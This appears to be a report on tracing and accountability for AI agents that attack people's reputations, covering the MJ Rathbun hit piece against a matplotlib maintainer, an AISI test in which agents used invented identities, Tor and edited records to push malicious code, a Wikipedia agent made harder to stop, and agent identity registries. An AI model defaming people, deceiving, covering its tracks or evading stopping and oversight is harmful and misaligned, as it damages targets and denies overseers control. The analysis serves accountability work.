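# Tracing and accountability for AI agents that attack people's reputations in public

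## Agents, operators and the links a tracing attempt must make

An AI agent is an AI model that a program runs in a loop and connects to tools such as a browser, an email account or a code repository. The program gives the model a task and a record of what has happened so far. The model returns an action, the program carries it out, and the result is added to the record for the next step. Nobody has to approve the steps, so an agent can research a named person, write an article about them and publish it online while whoever started it is asleep.

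In February 2026, an agent under the name MJ Rathbun published an article attacking a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its code. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) is the maintainer's own account. A reputational attack is public content meant to damage a named person's standing, whether its claims are false, misleading or true. The target is the person it names. Attribution means linking the content to an agent, then to an account, then to a legal person. Accountability means that the target, a platform or a court can make someone explain, correct, stop or pay for what the agent did. Attribution can succeed but lead only to someone who cannot pay, and a platform can delete an article without learning who was behind it.

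### Who stands behind a post, and what each party sees

The operator is the person or organisation that sets up and runs the agent, choosing its goal, standing instructions and tools. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Owns This Agent?* that operators can also alter whatever the agent reads before it reaches the model. An operator could in principle watch everything the agent does, but many do not. Shambaugh describes people who start an agent and come back a week later to see what it has done.

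The maker of the agent software supplies the loop and the connections to tools. MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, a free agent program. According to its documentation, OpenClaw runs on the operator's own computer or a rented server, keeps the session history there, and works with models from several companies. The maker therefore may have no record of what a particular copy did.

The model vendor is a company that serves a model over the internet and logs each call against a customer account. Chocron and colleagues assume that the log records the input, output, time, session and account for every call. The vendor does not see what the operator's program does with the output. Its log may well contain the command that published an article, but nothing distinguishes that session from millions of others. OpenAI's *Your data* also sets a default retention period of up to 30 days for abuse-monitoring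 logs, which may include prompts and responses, so the relevant log may be gone if a target discovers an article two months later.

The platform is the service on which the content appears, including the host of a website. GitHub, for example, hosts software projects and free web pages. Under its *Terms of Service*, in force since April 2026, a human must create each account and supply a valid email address, but a real name is optional unless the account is paid or belongs to a company. An individual may set up a "machine account" for automated tasks and is then responsible for what it does. The public sees a username and whatever else the user chose to share. GitHub may also hold private email addresses, payment details and access logs, but none of this information identifies the model that wrote a text. GitHub's *Guidelines for Legal Requests of User Data* commit it to releasing names,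 email addresses, billing information and certain network addresses only with the user's consent or on a subpoena or similar legal process. Fuller access logs require a court order or a search warrant, and GitHub normally warns the account's owner first.

The evidence is scattered, and no one party holds enough of it. Chocron and colleagues call this the observability gap and illustrate it with the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the attack and began to reconstruct it, while OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in an evaluation it was running. No one connected the attack to its source until the two investigations came together.

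Shambaugh wrote of "zero traceability" in a follow-up post. Chocron and colleagues are less pessimistic. They argue that agents act through the same accounts and networks as people, and that investigators can already solve individual incidents by combining platform records, payment trails and legal process. They add that investigators cannot keep up, because each case needs its own investigation across several organisations. This account seems to fit the records better than Shambaugh's. But a private person facing one hostile article has no investigators, and if following the trail is too expensive, they are left in much the same position as if there were none.

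### Hosted models and open weights

A hosted model runs on a vendor's computers, and the operator reaches it through an account. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) and run the model on their own hardware. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that people can then use and modify the model outside its developer's control, and that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones in capability.

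For tracing, where the model runs matters more than its licence. An operator who rents an open-weight model from a company such as Fireworks AI leaves the same kind of account-linked log as a customer of OpenAI, and Chocron and colleagues treat both as hosted. An operator who runs the model at home leaves no such log. NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent* shows that this is easy to do. The user points OpenClaw at a model server on the same machine and can enter any placeholder where a vendor would require an API key (the credential that identifies a paying customer). The platform account is then the only outside record of who ran the agent.

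Many operators use both vendor-hosted and local models. OpenClaw can route different agents to different vendors and switch vendors when one fails, so the record of a single agent's work may be spread across several companies' logs, with gaps where the agent used a local model.

### The chain of attribution

A tracing attempt starts from the published content and has to show that a particular agent produced it. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reports that on Moltbook, a site for agents, it can be impossible to tell post by post what one is looking at, and that many of the most popular posts about the site turned out to be fake. A person can write an attack and blame a machine, or the reverse. Where several agents cooperate, a log may record only the last one to act. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that hands a task to a second agent, which then calls an outside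 service. The log records the second agent's call but omits the agent that began the task.

The next link runs from the agent to an account, and there are usually two: the platform account used to publish the article and the vendor account billed for the model calls behind it. The platform can find its account immediately, without knowing anything about agents, but may hold little more than an email address. The vendor usually has payment details on file, but it needs something to search for to find the relevant session.

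The next link runs from the account to a legal person. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes only two links, from action to agent and from agent to legal principal, which are joined in a legal proceeding. The account should be a separate link because technical methods tend to stop there. Chocron and colleagues define agent attribution as determining the responsible operator, but a vendor following their protocol produces a ranked list of matching sessions and the accounts behind them. Putting a name to an account requires the vendor's customer records and, for an outsider, legal process. He and colleagues also warn that the name may belong to a straw principal, a real and identifiable person who is not the one responsible.

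Beyond the chain lies the sanction: a correction, damages, a closed account.

Suppose Ines, who checks submissions to an online archive of local history, rejects a batch of entries from an agent. The next day, a page on a free web host accuses her of taking bribes to keep a family out of the archive. If only anonymous reposts survive, she cannot show which agent wrote the page, or that any agent did. If she can tie the page to a known agent, but the host has deleted its records and no vendor can find the session, she cannot find out who operates the agent. If the host does produce the account details, they may consist only of a throwaway email address and the network address of an anonymising service. Even if she learns the operator's name and wins in court, the operator may live in a country that will not enforce the judgment. In each case, Ines gets no explanation, correction or compensation.

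She might still get the page taken down, because a host can delete it without knowing who wrote it. GitHub's *Acceptable Use Policies*, for instance, prohibit libellous and defamatory content. But the agent can post the same page on another host an hour later.

### Four aims and the checks that serve them

Proposals for dealing with such attacks tend to conflate four aims: establishing that a machine wrote the text, identifying which agent wrote it, identifying who is accountable for that agent, and preventing further attacks.

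Readers may discount the text if they know a machine wrote it, but this is uncertain. *The bot that bit back* (2026), from HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, argues that machine-written text can seem more objective than text by a human author with visible interests. Knowing that a machine wrote the text also doesn't help Ines find someone to write to.

If a platform knows which agent carried out an attack, it can block that agent and link the attack to others. But it is hard to define what counts as one agent. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, observe that agents can copy themselves, split, merge and vanish, and that a "single" agent is often several instances running on different models. They distinguish "thin" identity, which ties an action to a human, from "thick" identity, which tells agents apart, and a platform can establish either without the other.

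Legal redress depends on the thin kind. He and his colleagues compare four bases for accountability (observing agents, giving them reputations, constraining them in advance, and attributing their actions to a legal person) and conclude that only the last gives an injured party a remedy. They helped to build China's national identity system for agents, so they have a stake in that answer. They are surely right about damages, since a lawsuit needs a defendant. The argument is weaker when the target mainly wants the page taken down.

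Prevention is different again, because some preventive measures work without anyone learning a name.

| Check | What it supplies | Aim it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance label: a visible or machine-readable mark on content or an account | A sign that the content is AI-generated or the account automated | Knowing that a machine wrote the text |
| Agent ID: an identifier that outsiders can check against a record of the responsible person | A stable name for the agent and a route to its operator | Knowing which agent did it and who answers for it |
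| Model vendor's logs | The session and customer account behind the model calls | Knowing who answers for it; also stopping an agent that is still active |
| Rate limit: a cap on how much an account can post in a given time | Fewer posts from each account | Preventing the next attack, or shrinking it |
| Operator liability | A legal duty to pay or put things right | Making a known operator answer; preventing attacks by operators who expect to be caught |

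Liability depends on one of the identifying checks having worked, because a court cannot make an unidentified operator pay. Those checks are still immature. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that identity frameworks for agents were too new to know whether they would work at scale, and that fairly simple editing could remove or forge watermarks, the hidden patterns that some labelling schemes rely on.

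### Malicious operators, careless operators and disobedient agents

Chocron and colleagues sort harm by whether the operator intended it. For accountability, it helps to divide the unintended cases further, into those where the operator was careless and those where the operator took reasonable care but the agent acted against the operator's wishes.

A malicious operator intends to damage the target and plans around the checks. They can strip labels, open accounts with throwaway addresses, spread posts over many accounts to stay under a rate limit, and run the model on their own computer. Liability fits this operator best in principle because the intent is clear, but it is also hardest to apply to them.

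Careless operators are much easier to trace than those who mean to hide. Chocron and colleagues imagine a company that tells an agent to reduce cancellations. The agent finds that guilt-laden messages work, and escalates until it is harassing customers. Because the company never meant to hide, its vendor account is genuine and any default labels are still in place. Once a vendor or platform finds the account, a warning may be enough to resolve the problem. The threat of liability can also help, because the operator can choose to supervise the agent more closely.

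When an agent acts against its operator's wishes, tracing may lead to someone who is as surprised as the target and willing to switch the agent off. Shambaugh explains one way this can happen. An OpenClaw agent takes its personality from a text file that both it and its operator can edit, so it may no longer be following the instructions the operator wrote. Arbel and colleagues argue that human liability will not be enough in such cases, because agents make countless decisions that no human reviews. They want the law to act on agents directly, through a new kind of company that AIs run and identifiable humans own. HIIG takes a less radical approach, distinguishing responsibility for a particular statement from responsibility for running a system that can produce such statements. It suggests that the second kind may suit cases where no human decided what the agent would say.

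The line between an operator's carelessness and an agent's disobedience is blurred, and an operator who ignores an agent for a week can hardly claim to be its victim. In the days after the attack, Shambaugh could not tell whether a human had ordered it or the agent had produced it unprompted, and he thought the difference mattered little. That is fair as far as the damage to a target is concerned, but the difference matters a good deal when choosing a check, because a label or an agent ID that works on a careless operator may do nothing against a determined one. The best evidence of which case it was, the instructions and the session history, is often on the operator's own computer, where the target can get it only after the tracing has succeeded.

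## What could be traced in the known cases

The attack on Scott Shambaugh has a fuller public record than any other, and he compiled most of it himself. He helps maintain matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026 the agent MJ Rathbun opened a pull request (a proposed code change) to replace one array function with a faster equivalent in three places. The agent measured a 36% gain in speed. Shambaugh closed the request because matplotlib's maintainers want all new code to involve a person who understands the change, and because he had written up the task as practice for newcomers. The maintainers later decided that they would have rejected the change anyway, because the speed gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines.

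The agent replied with an article of about 1,100 words, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The agent called Shambaugh a hypocrite because the project had accepted a 25% speed-up from him, and attributed his decision to insecurity and fear of competition. Shambaugh says the article presented invented details as fact and ignored the context. He also calls it defamatory, which is a separate legal question.

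According to *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), a post dated 11 February, the agent looked up Shambaugh's profile, searched his past contributions, wrote the article, published it through GitHub's free web hosting and linked to it from the closed request. It also planned to watch whether he responded. Another post, with the same date in its web address, opened with an admission that the agent had "crossed a line"; Longterm Wiki keeps a copy. If that date is right, the apology came before Shambaugh published his own account, so the uproar that followed cannot have prompted it. The article attacking him stayed online after the apology.

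Shambaugh told his story on 12 February and it spread quickly. The agent kept submitting code to other projects and blogging about it. Six days after the attack, its operator came forward anonymously. Shambaugh asked the operator to switch the agent off and GitHub to keep the account visible as a public record. The agent then posted some more information about itself and shut down, according to Sysdig's *The incredibly strange behavior of MJ Rathbun*.

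### From the article to a machine

Linking the article to an account was easy because the same GitHub account had opened the pull request, hosted the blog and posted the comment connecting the two. The agent also identified itself as running on OpenClaw.

It was harder to show that a machine was running the account. Shambaugh publicly asked for help with the activity data, and a reader, Robert Lehmann, sent him a spreadsheet and a method for collecting more. Shambaugh found that the account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The article appeared eight hours into that period. He also plotted the activity by time of day, but gave the result little weight because the agent was often responding to other people, so the plot mostly showed when American users were active.

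The account was active for 59 hours straight, longer than a person could keep typing, so a program was almost certainly running it. The agent also researched and wrote posts of around 1,000 words back to back, faster than a person could have done by hand. This evidence does not show whose idea the attack was, because the operator could message the agent at any time during those 59 hours, and a one-line instruction would have left no trace on GitHub.

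### The operator's statement

Shambaugh had asked anyone claiming to operate the agent to prove it by sending him a unique key and then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts. The operator's statement appeared on the agent's blog, which similarly shows that whoever posted it controlled the blog, but not who that was.

The operator called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. OpenClaw ran on a sandboxed virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the operator's own files, and had its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several vendors so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing. Keeping an agent away from personal accounts is sensible because it stops private data from leaking, but it also removes the personal details an investigator would look for.

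The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was published, and wrote that most of their messages were five to ten words long, such as "you respond, dont ask me". A key clause of the denial, as Shambaugh reproduces it, reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The operator probably left out a "not", but the clause as written is weak support for the denial.

The operator and the agent also gave different accounts of how the agent was corrected, though both placed the correction after the attack. The operator remembered only telling the agent to act more professionally. In a GitHub comment, the agent cited advice to work things out with maintainers and stop wasting tokens (the units of text that vendors charge for) on arguments. But the agent also claimed in that comment to have deployed itself, and Shambaugh advises against giving the comment much weight.

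The writing style is better evidence. The operator's statement rambles and contains spelling mistakes, while the agent's posts are full of bold type, lists and short lead-in questions. The statement also has curly apostrophes where the posts have straight ones, which suggested to Shambaugh that someone had written it in a word processor and pasted it in. These differences are decent evidence that a person wrote the statement and a model wrote the posts. The comparison wouldn't work against an operator who expected it, since anyone can ask a model for spelling mistakes or change an apostrophe.

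The operator also published the agent's personality file, SOUL.md. Its first lines describe the agent as a "scientific programming God". The file includes instructions to have strong opinions, not to stand down when right, to champion free speech, not to be an asshole, and not to leak private information. It contains no instruction to attack anyone and none of the elaborate wording that people use to get around a model's safety training. Both the operator and the agent could edit the file. The operator could not say when the lines about standing down and free speech were added, but said that the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on.

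In its last days the agent posted a copy of the file that matches the operator's, apart from several missing lines at the end. Shambaugh counts the match in favour of the operator's story but allows that the whole file may be made up. The match seems weak support, because the operator could post to the same blog and could have supplied both copies. In the text that Shambaugh published, the paragraph beginning "Don't stand down" has curly apostrophes and every other line has straight ones. That paragraph may have been added separately from the rest, perhaps by a person who pasted it in. This is only a slight clue, since models can produce curly apostrophes and agents can copy text from web pages.

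### Did the agent act alone?

Shambaugh, the target of the article, estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published it without instruction, review or approval. He gives a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. These are his personal judgements, but he sets out the evidence for each.

The 75% covers scenarios ranging from the operator writing a combative personality file and paying too little attention to the result, to the agent gradually making the file combative through its own edits. Shambaugh thinks what happened was somewhere between the two, and that the operator then found the uproar too interesting to shut the agent down.

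As evidence that the operator directed the attack, he points out that the operator was anonymous, waited six days and gave only a half-hearted apology. Someone also launched a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within an hour or two of the story going viral. This would give an operator a motive, though he suspects opportunists launched it. As evidence that a human posed as the agent, he cites the lack of any earlier attack of this kind and a Tsinghua University estimate that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook.

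Sceptics think Shambaugh overstates the agent's autonomy. Daniel Feenberg, commenting on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), a short post on a security blog, objected that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt. On Shambaugh's own site, a commenter called Évelyne argued that the attack departed too sharply from the tone and concerns of the agent's other posts. She imagined an operator who enjoyed playing a character through the agent, took the rejection personally, and used the character to retaliate. Another commenter pointed out that such an operator need not have asked for a hit piece, because a request for an emotional response to discrimination would have been enough, and a model would be less likely to refuse it.

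Shambaugh's main argument against a troll is that the agent apologised and attacked nobody else. This is evidence that the operator didn't set out to cause trouble, but it is much weaker evidence against Évelyne's operator, who lost their temper once and may have regretted it. Twenty per cent therefore looks a little low, although the public evidence can't support a precise figure.

Feenberg is right that the prompts would settle the matter, but Shambaugh has only the record of what the agent did on GitHub. He found clues to the operator's location and demographic but withheld them to avoid a witch hunt. He says he asked GitHub to preserve the account, but does not mention asking it to identify the owner. The case therefore does not show whether a subpoena or a search of vendor logs would have identified the operator.

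### The effect on readers

Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen online sided with the agent. These comments appeared mostly where people had linked directly to the agent's blog. Readers who came through his own post or the full GitHub discussion were more likely to take his side.

This is the only figure for the attack's effect, and it is very weak. Shambaugh gave no count and did not say which sites he had read. People who comment are not typical readers, and some of the commenters may have been agents. A person can also think that matplotlib should accept good code from machines without believing that Shambaugh is insecure or prejudiced, and the estimate does not separate the two views. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* later gave the figure as roughly a quarter of the people who commented on the controversy,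 and left out that these were only the comments Shambaugh happened to see.

If the difference between the two groups of readers is real, the attack worked better on people who read it without any context. But the two groups may have differed from the start, since someone who shares the agent's blog approvingly probably has like-minded followers.

The technology site Ars Technica then ran an article on the affair with quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI had invented. Within days it withdrew the article and admitted the fabrication, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh saw this as accountability working normally, because readers knew which publication to blame and the publication had a reputation to protect. But Ars Technica had at first explained only that the article fell short of its standards, which led some people to doubt the attack itself.

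### An operator with complete records

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, investigated its own agents. It had set them a hacking challenge with open internet access and the vendors' filters against cyber misuse switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

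In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the request in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. A maintainer spotted the malicious code and rejected it.

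The AISI case shows how much easier it is to trace an agent from the operator's side. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff found the pull request and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. They then searched the transcripts of all 122 runs with automated scans and expert readers. The agent was applying pressure rather than publishing an attack on anyone's reputation, and it ran in a configuration that the public cannot buy.

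AISI had the prompts and transcripts, so it could say that nobody had instructed the agent to deceive people. Shambaugh could only estimate the odds on the equivalent question in his own case. AISI could also report that it had misconfigured some of the prompts, which led agents to believe that they could not solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope. Even with complete records, AISI was uncertain how far the model recognised that the people were real, according to a passage that Willison (2026) quotes from the technical paper.

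The maintainer had much less information to work with. The accounts were in the names of invented people, and the agent had used Tor to get past some of GitHub's restrictions, so at least some network addresses would probably have been useless for tracing. One agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents followed them, so a single account could have been used by several agents.

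The activity began on 25 July, three days before AISI noticed it. After the investigation, AISI told GitHub, and together they removed what the agents had left behind and notified the users involved. Without that disclosure, the maintainer probably could not have traced the accounts to a British government institute.

Outsiders still depend largely on AISI's own version of events. Scientific American reports that AISI declined interview requests. AISI says it plans to have METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, review the incident, but the two were still working out the review's scope.

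### An operator with a name

An agent that edited Wikipedia is a closer comparison to MJ Rathbun, because it also published complaints about people who had rejected its work. *TomWikiAssist*, a detailed account on The Wikipedian, a blog about Wikipedia, dates the agent's first edits to the first week of March 2026. On 6 March, volunteers flagged its writing as AI-generated. The agent then disclosed that it ran on Claude, Anthropic's model, through OpenClaw.

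An editor stopped the agent by posting a text string that triggers a safety feature in Claude and makes it stop responding. Another editor then blocked the account for running an unapproved bot. Days later, the blocking editor asked what the agent had been for. The agent answered at length and volunteered its operator's full name. When the first editor tried the string again, it had no effect, and the agent posted a complaint accusing that editor of incivility and harassment. Wikipedia then removed the agent's access to its own discussion page, the one place where a blocked account can normally still write.

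TomWikiAssist (2026) gave its side in *The Interrogation*, on a blog hosted by GitHub. It accepted the block as "fair", but portrayed the questions about its operator as an interrogation and accused one editor, by username, of trying to manipulate it. This is mild as an attack on anyone's reputation, because the editor really had posted the string and a username exposes a person less than a full name does. The Wikipedian notes that the agent left out its own complaint against that editor.

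The agent's version of events is also wrong about timing. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026) quotes a passage in which the agent claimed to have been editing for weeks before anyone flagged it. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) agrees with The Wikipedian that the agent's Wikipedia account started in the first week of March, only days before anyone flagged it.

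The name the agent gave for its operator could have been false too, as The Wikipedian points out. The disclosure also created a problem for editors, because Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing a contributor's identity and nobody knew whether the rule covered an agent exposing its own operator. One editor emailed the account to ask whether the operator was there, but the agent did not reply.

404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* broke the story, and Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial software company Covexent, answered the site's questions as the agent's operator. His name came from the agent's own disclosure and his willingness to talk, without any registry of agents or help from a model vendor.

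### What a known operator changed

Because the operator was known, reporters could ask him who had decided what. The agent had claimed that Jacobs set a general direction while it chose the articles. Jacobs gave much the same account, according to ForkLog, saying that he let the agent work alone after its first few edits and stopped following it closely. But according to Gizmodo, he also told 404 Media that he "might have suggested" that it write about its experience on Wikipedia, which the agent had not mentioned in its post. The interview thus revealed Jacobs's possible part in the complaints, which the public evidence could not have shown. In Shambaugh's case, there was no named person to question.

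The editors got little else from it. Jacobs called the ban an overreaction and objected to their attempts to find out who ran the agent. Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy* reports that he told Nieman Lab he did not see what the fuss was about. None of these accounts mentions an apology or a correction. The Wikipedian reports that the editor the agent accused searched its public code history and found that the operator had changed the code between the two uses of the stopping string. If so, the operator had made the agent harder to stop. The block did work, but an editor had imposed it before anyone knew the operator's name.

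The anonymous operator of MJ Rathbun arguably gave Shambaugh more than the Wikipedia editors received. He got an explanation, a grudging apology and the personality file, and the agent stopped after he asked. But his story had drawn enormous attention and the accusations against him were harsher, while the Wikipedia agent had published little that called for correction. Shambaugh also had no way to test the explanation, or to demand more if the operator had refused. Knowing an operator's name did not by itself get the editors a remedy, and AISI's much fuller response came from a public institution with complete records and a reputation to protect. The three cases differ in too many ways to show which differences mattered.

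Even a generous count of the known cases includes only two agents that published complaints about particular people, one of them mild, and one test in which an agent used false identities to pressure a maintainer. Other incidents from 2026 show that outsiders can sometimes trace agents, but none involved an attack on someone's reputation. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that the foundation behind Wikipedia attributed a series of unapproved and possibly malicious edits to OpenAI's agents, and described others as only "likely" OpenAI's.

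There may be many more attacks than the known ones. Under Shambaugh's last post, a commenter wrote that a stalker had used 300 bots to harass her with her own personal information until she deleted her page. Nobody has verified her story, and she had no public code history to analyse. Both agents that published complaints had openly said they were machines. The Wikipedian reports that on 19 March editors flagged a suspected agent called HermeneuticMind that behaved differently. It ignored warnings and connected through residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. It stopped without comment when editors blocked it, and The Wikipedian names no operator.

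## Identity schemes: registering an agent to a responsible person

The operator of MJ Rathbun came forward without giving a name, and Wikipedia's editors learned who ran the agent in their case only because the agent told them. An agent ID would put the operator's identity on record beforehand. The operator registers the agent with a body that has verified the operator's identity, and the agent receives a credential it can show to platforms. If the agent later harms someone, the registration can be traced to the operator. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) compare the identifier to a licence plate, which means little to a passer-by but can be matched to a name in the registry.

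Regulators in Singapore and China have called for agents to have identities that can be traced to someone accountable, and companies already sell identity products for agents. He and colleagues describe these products as registering every agent to a human or organisational sponsor and letting the operator's own company monitor what the agent does. This helps a business keep track of its agents but gives an outsider like Shambaugh little to look up.

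Three designs would serve outsiders better, and they differ mainly in who keeps the link between agent and person. Hadfield and colleagues describe a workshop on 8 and 9 August 2026 where 25 people from universities, AI companies, industry, standards bodies and regulators worked on the first. China's government has built the second as national infrastructure. The account by He and colleagues was written before its public launch, planned for the third quarter of 2026, so has no performance figures. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes the third, a formal model without a central registry.

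### Enrolment and the credential

In the Chinese design, individual operators first prove who they are, partly through a facial check, to an online identity service run by the Ministry of Public Security. Companies go through the national register of organisations instead. The identity service then confirms to the State Information Center (SIC), the government body behind the agent registry, that the person is real, and sends a reference number in place of the name. The number stays the same for that person's dealings with SIC but differs for every other organisation, so nobody can match people across databases by comparing numbers.

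The operator next installs a connector from SIC alongside the agent. The agent holds a secret private key that it uses to sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures. SIC registers the public key and issues a credential showing that the agent is registered to a verified person. The credential does not contain the person's name or the reference number. The operator must register each additional agent but does not repeat the facial check.

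When the agent uses a service that requires accountability, the connector generates a fresh proof from the credential. The service checks the proof, confirms that the agent has a verified owner, and keeps the record. On a web host, such a record could show which agent uploaded a page, but it would not cover copies of the text that somebody posted on another site. He and colleagues concede that investigators would need ordinary evidence for anything an agent does outside these checks.

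In the workshop's looser version, the agent registers through a third-party registry, which ties it to a responsible person or company and gives it a pseudonymous identifier. The registry can also hold a profile of the agent, covering its models, their evaluations, what the agent may do, who authorised it and what it is trying to achieve. Each platform chooses whether to ignore identity, confirm only that the identifier exists, or ask for parts of the profile. Hadfield and colleagues expect stricter checks for riskier acts, such as opening a bank account, and think that companies could start with existing technical standards and without a new law. They do not explain how the registry would verify the responsible person. If it accepted any name and email address, it would hold little more information about that person than GitHub holds about the owner of a free account.

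Anyone can create a decentralised identifier without a registrar by generating a pair of keys, and whoever holds the private key controls it. A shared public record, usually a blockchain that no single party can rewrite, stores the public key so that others can check signatures. Signatures alone show only that the same key signed today's post and last week's. A separate credential links the agent to a responsible person, who uses it to grant the agent limited authority for a limited time. Ramil and colleagues attach that grant to whatever identifier the person already uses online, such as an ordinary web login. If the operator opened the login with a throwaway email address, investigators can trace the agent no further than that address, even if the cryptography is sound.

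### Who can unmask the operator

Suppose the agent that accused Ines of taking bribes had a Chinese credential, and the web host kept the record of the upload. Neither Ines nor the host could look up the operator. A legal authority would have to order SIC to hand over the agent's reference number, and then order the ministry's service to turn the number into a name. Neither agency ever holds both the link from agent to number and the link from number to name. He and colleagues accept that a victim therefore can't get the name without a legal authority. They defend the choice by arguing that any private route to the name would also be open to the businesses that the design protects operators from.

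It is unclear whether Ines could get an authority to act. He et al. justify tracing by pointing to fraud, breach of contract and torts, the class of civil wrongs that usually includes defamation. But they also give civil disputes, which would include a libel claim over a single web page, as one example of how a tracing power meant for serious crime might spread to other uses.

The separation between the agencies is also weaker than it may sound. It rests on mandates and procedures, so no technical control would stop an improper order, and both agencies belong to one state that can compel them. Each may log its own part of a trace, but nobody can currently combine the logs into a full record, and the operator is not told about the trace. He and colleagues acknowledge that a cryptographic scheme requiring several key-holders to cooperate to reveal a name would resist abuse better. They did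 not build one because that would have required re-engineering the ministry's identity service.

Hadfield and colleagues describe two ways to find out who is responsible for an agent. In one passage, platforms and third parties trace the agent by sending requests to the registry. In another, a neutral party holds sensitive data in escrow and discloses it only through due process, after the agent has caused harm. Ines would be better off with the simple request because she could write to the registry without hiring a lawyer, but it would also help anyone who wanted to find and harass an operator. The agent's profile may also name the responsible person, in which case a platform with access to it would know from the start. The proposal leaves these choices open, though they are the most important ones in the design for a target.

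With decentralised identifiers, nobody has a general power to unmask the person behind an agent. If a bank or public office had vouched for the human who authorised the agent, a court could ask it for the name, but if the humans had only vouched for themselves, the court would have nobody to ask. Ramil and colleagues also mention collateral put up in advance to back an agent's actions. In principle, it could be used to compensate a target without revealing anyone's name, although somebody would still have to decide whether the claim was valid.

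Every route is harder across borders. A Chinese agent credential has no standing in Europe or the United States, and He and colleagues know of no agreement between countries to recognise each other's agent identities. They argue that a country with strong courts should refuse tracing requests from a country without them unless the requests meet the first country's standards of due process. If countries follow that advice, an operator could register honestly in one country and still be out of reach for a target in another.

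### Copies, forks and revocation

If an operator copies an agent along with its private key, the copy produces the same signatures as the original. The Chinese system lets helper agents share the connector and key of the agent that started them. The record then identifies only the group, which He et al. list as a limitation. This hardly matters for Ines, because every agent in the group leads to the same person, but a platform cannot tell which helper misbehaved and block only that one.

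A copy with a new key needs its own registration. Hadfield and colleagues want ID systems to track which agents were copied from which, and to work whether an agent exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years, but they do not describe a mechanism. Ramil and colleagues cite the same problem to argue that central registries are poorly suited to agents that are forked, cloned and retired at machine speed. A decentralised identifier costs almost nothing to create, so every copy can have one, but an attacker can also create as many as they like, as Ramil and colleagues assume in their threat model.

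Their defence is to tie the identifier to registered fingerprints of the agent's model and behaviour, as well as to a key. A platform would check the agent against these fingerprints to detect whether someone had swapped in a different model. This would have worked badly for MJ Rathbun, which changed models and had an editable personality file, so ordinary use could have looked like tampering.

Platforms may also want to know whether an agent that attacked someone on one site is active on another. In the Chinese system, they could find out by comparing records, since an agent's public identifier is the same everywhere. The workshop's identifiers are "pairwise", which in identity systems usually means a different identifier for each relationship. Hadfield and colleagues do not specify which parties make up the pair, but if each platform received its own identifier for an agent, only the registry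 could tell that two platforms were dealing with the same agent.

Revocation takes effect quickly in the Chinese system because services check the credential at each call, so a revoked agent fails the next check. SIC can cut off all of one person's agents without learning who the person is. The rules allow this only when an authorised government agency asks, and He and colleagues say it remains unsettled which agencies qualify and how an operator could appeal. Platforms lose some power to keep abusers out, because a platform that blocks an abusive agent cannot tell whether a new agent belongs to the same person. The operator can therefore register another agent and come back.

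### The AI AGENT Act

In the United States, Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would create a federal registry, but the bill is about competition. It would let consumers choose an agent to shop, post and change account settings for them on large platforms, and stop those platforms from shutting out rivals to their own agents. Warner released a draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reports that it is pending before the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation.

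The June draft of the Office of Senator Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) would require anyone who offers such an agent to register first with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. The FTC could let providers vouch for themselves, after which the FTC or an approved certification body would have 180 days to evaluate the registration. People who run an agent for their own use also count as providers, so someone with OpenClaw on a laptop would have to register before using it through a platform's interface for agents.

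It is less clear that the registry would hold a person's name for every agent. CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* reports that providers would have to link each agent to its human operator's identity. The closest provisions in the draft are vaguer. They require that a request for access on a user's behalf be verifiable, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology find or write standards for verifying an agent's identity and registration status. The Office of Senator Warner's (2026) summary of the bill likewise describes agents that show websites they have valid authorisation, which need not reveal who gave it.

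None of this would help Ines much. The duties that the draft places on agents protect the agent's own user. An agent must keep records of what it does, but it gives them to its user, who can have them deleted. Users, large platforms and agents may complain to the FTC that someone has broken the Act, but the draft has no procedure for a person whom an agent has attacked. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the draft does not settle who bears the loss when an agent acts without authorisation. The draft also does not cover an agent that takes over a browser and uses a platform as if it were the user, and it seems not to cover one that posts through its own ordinary account, as MJ Rathbun did.

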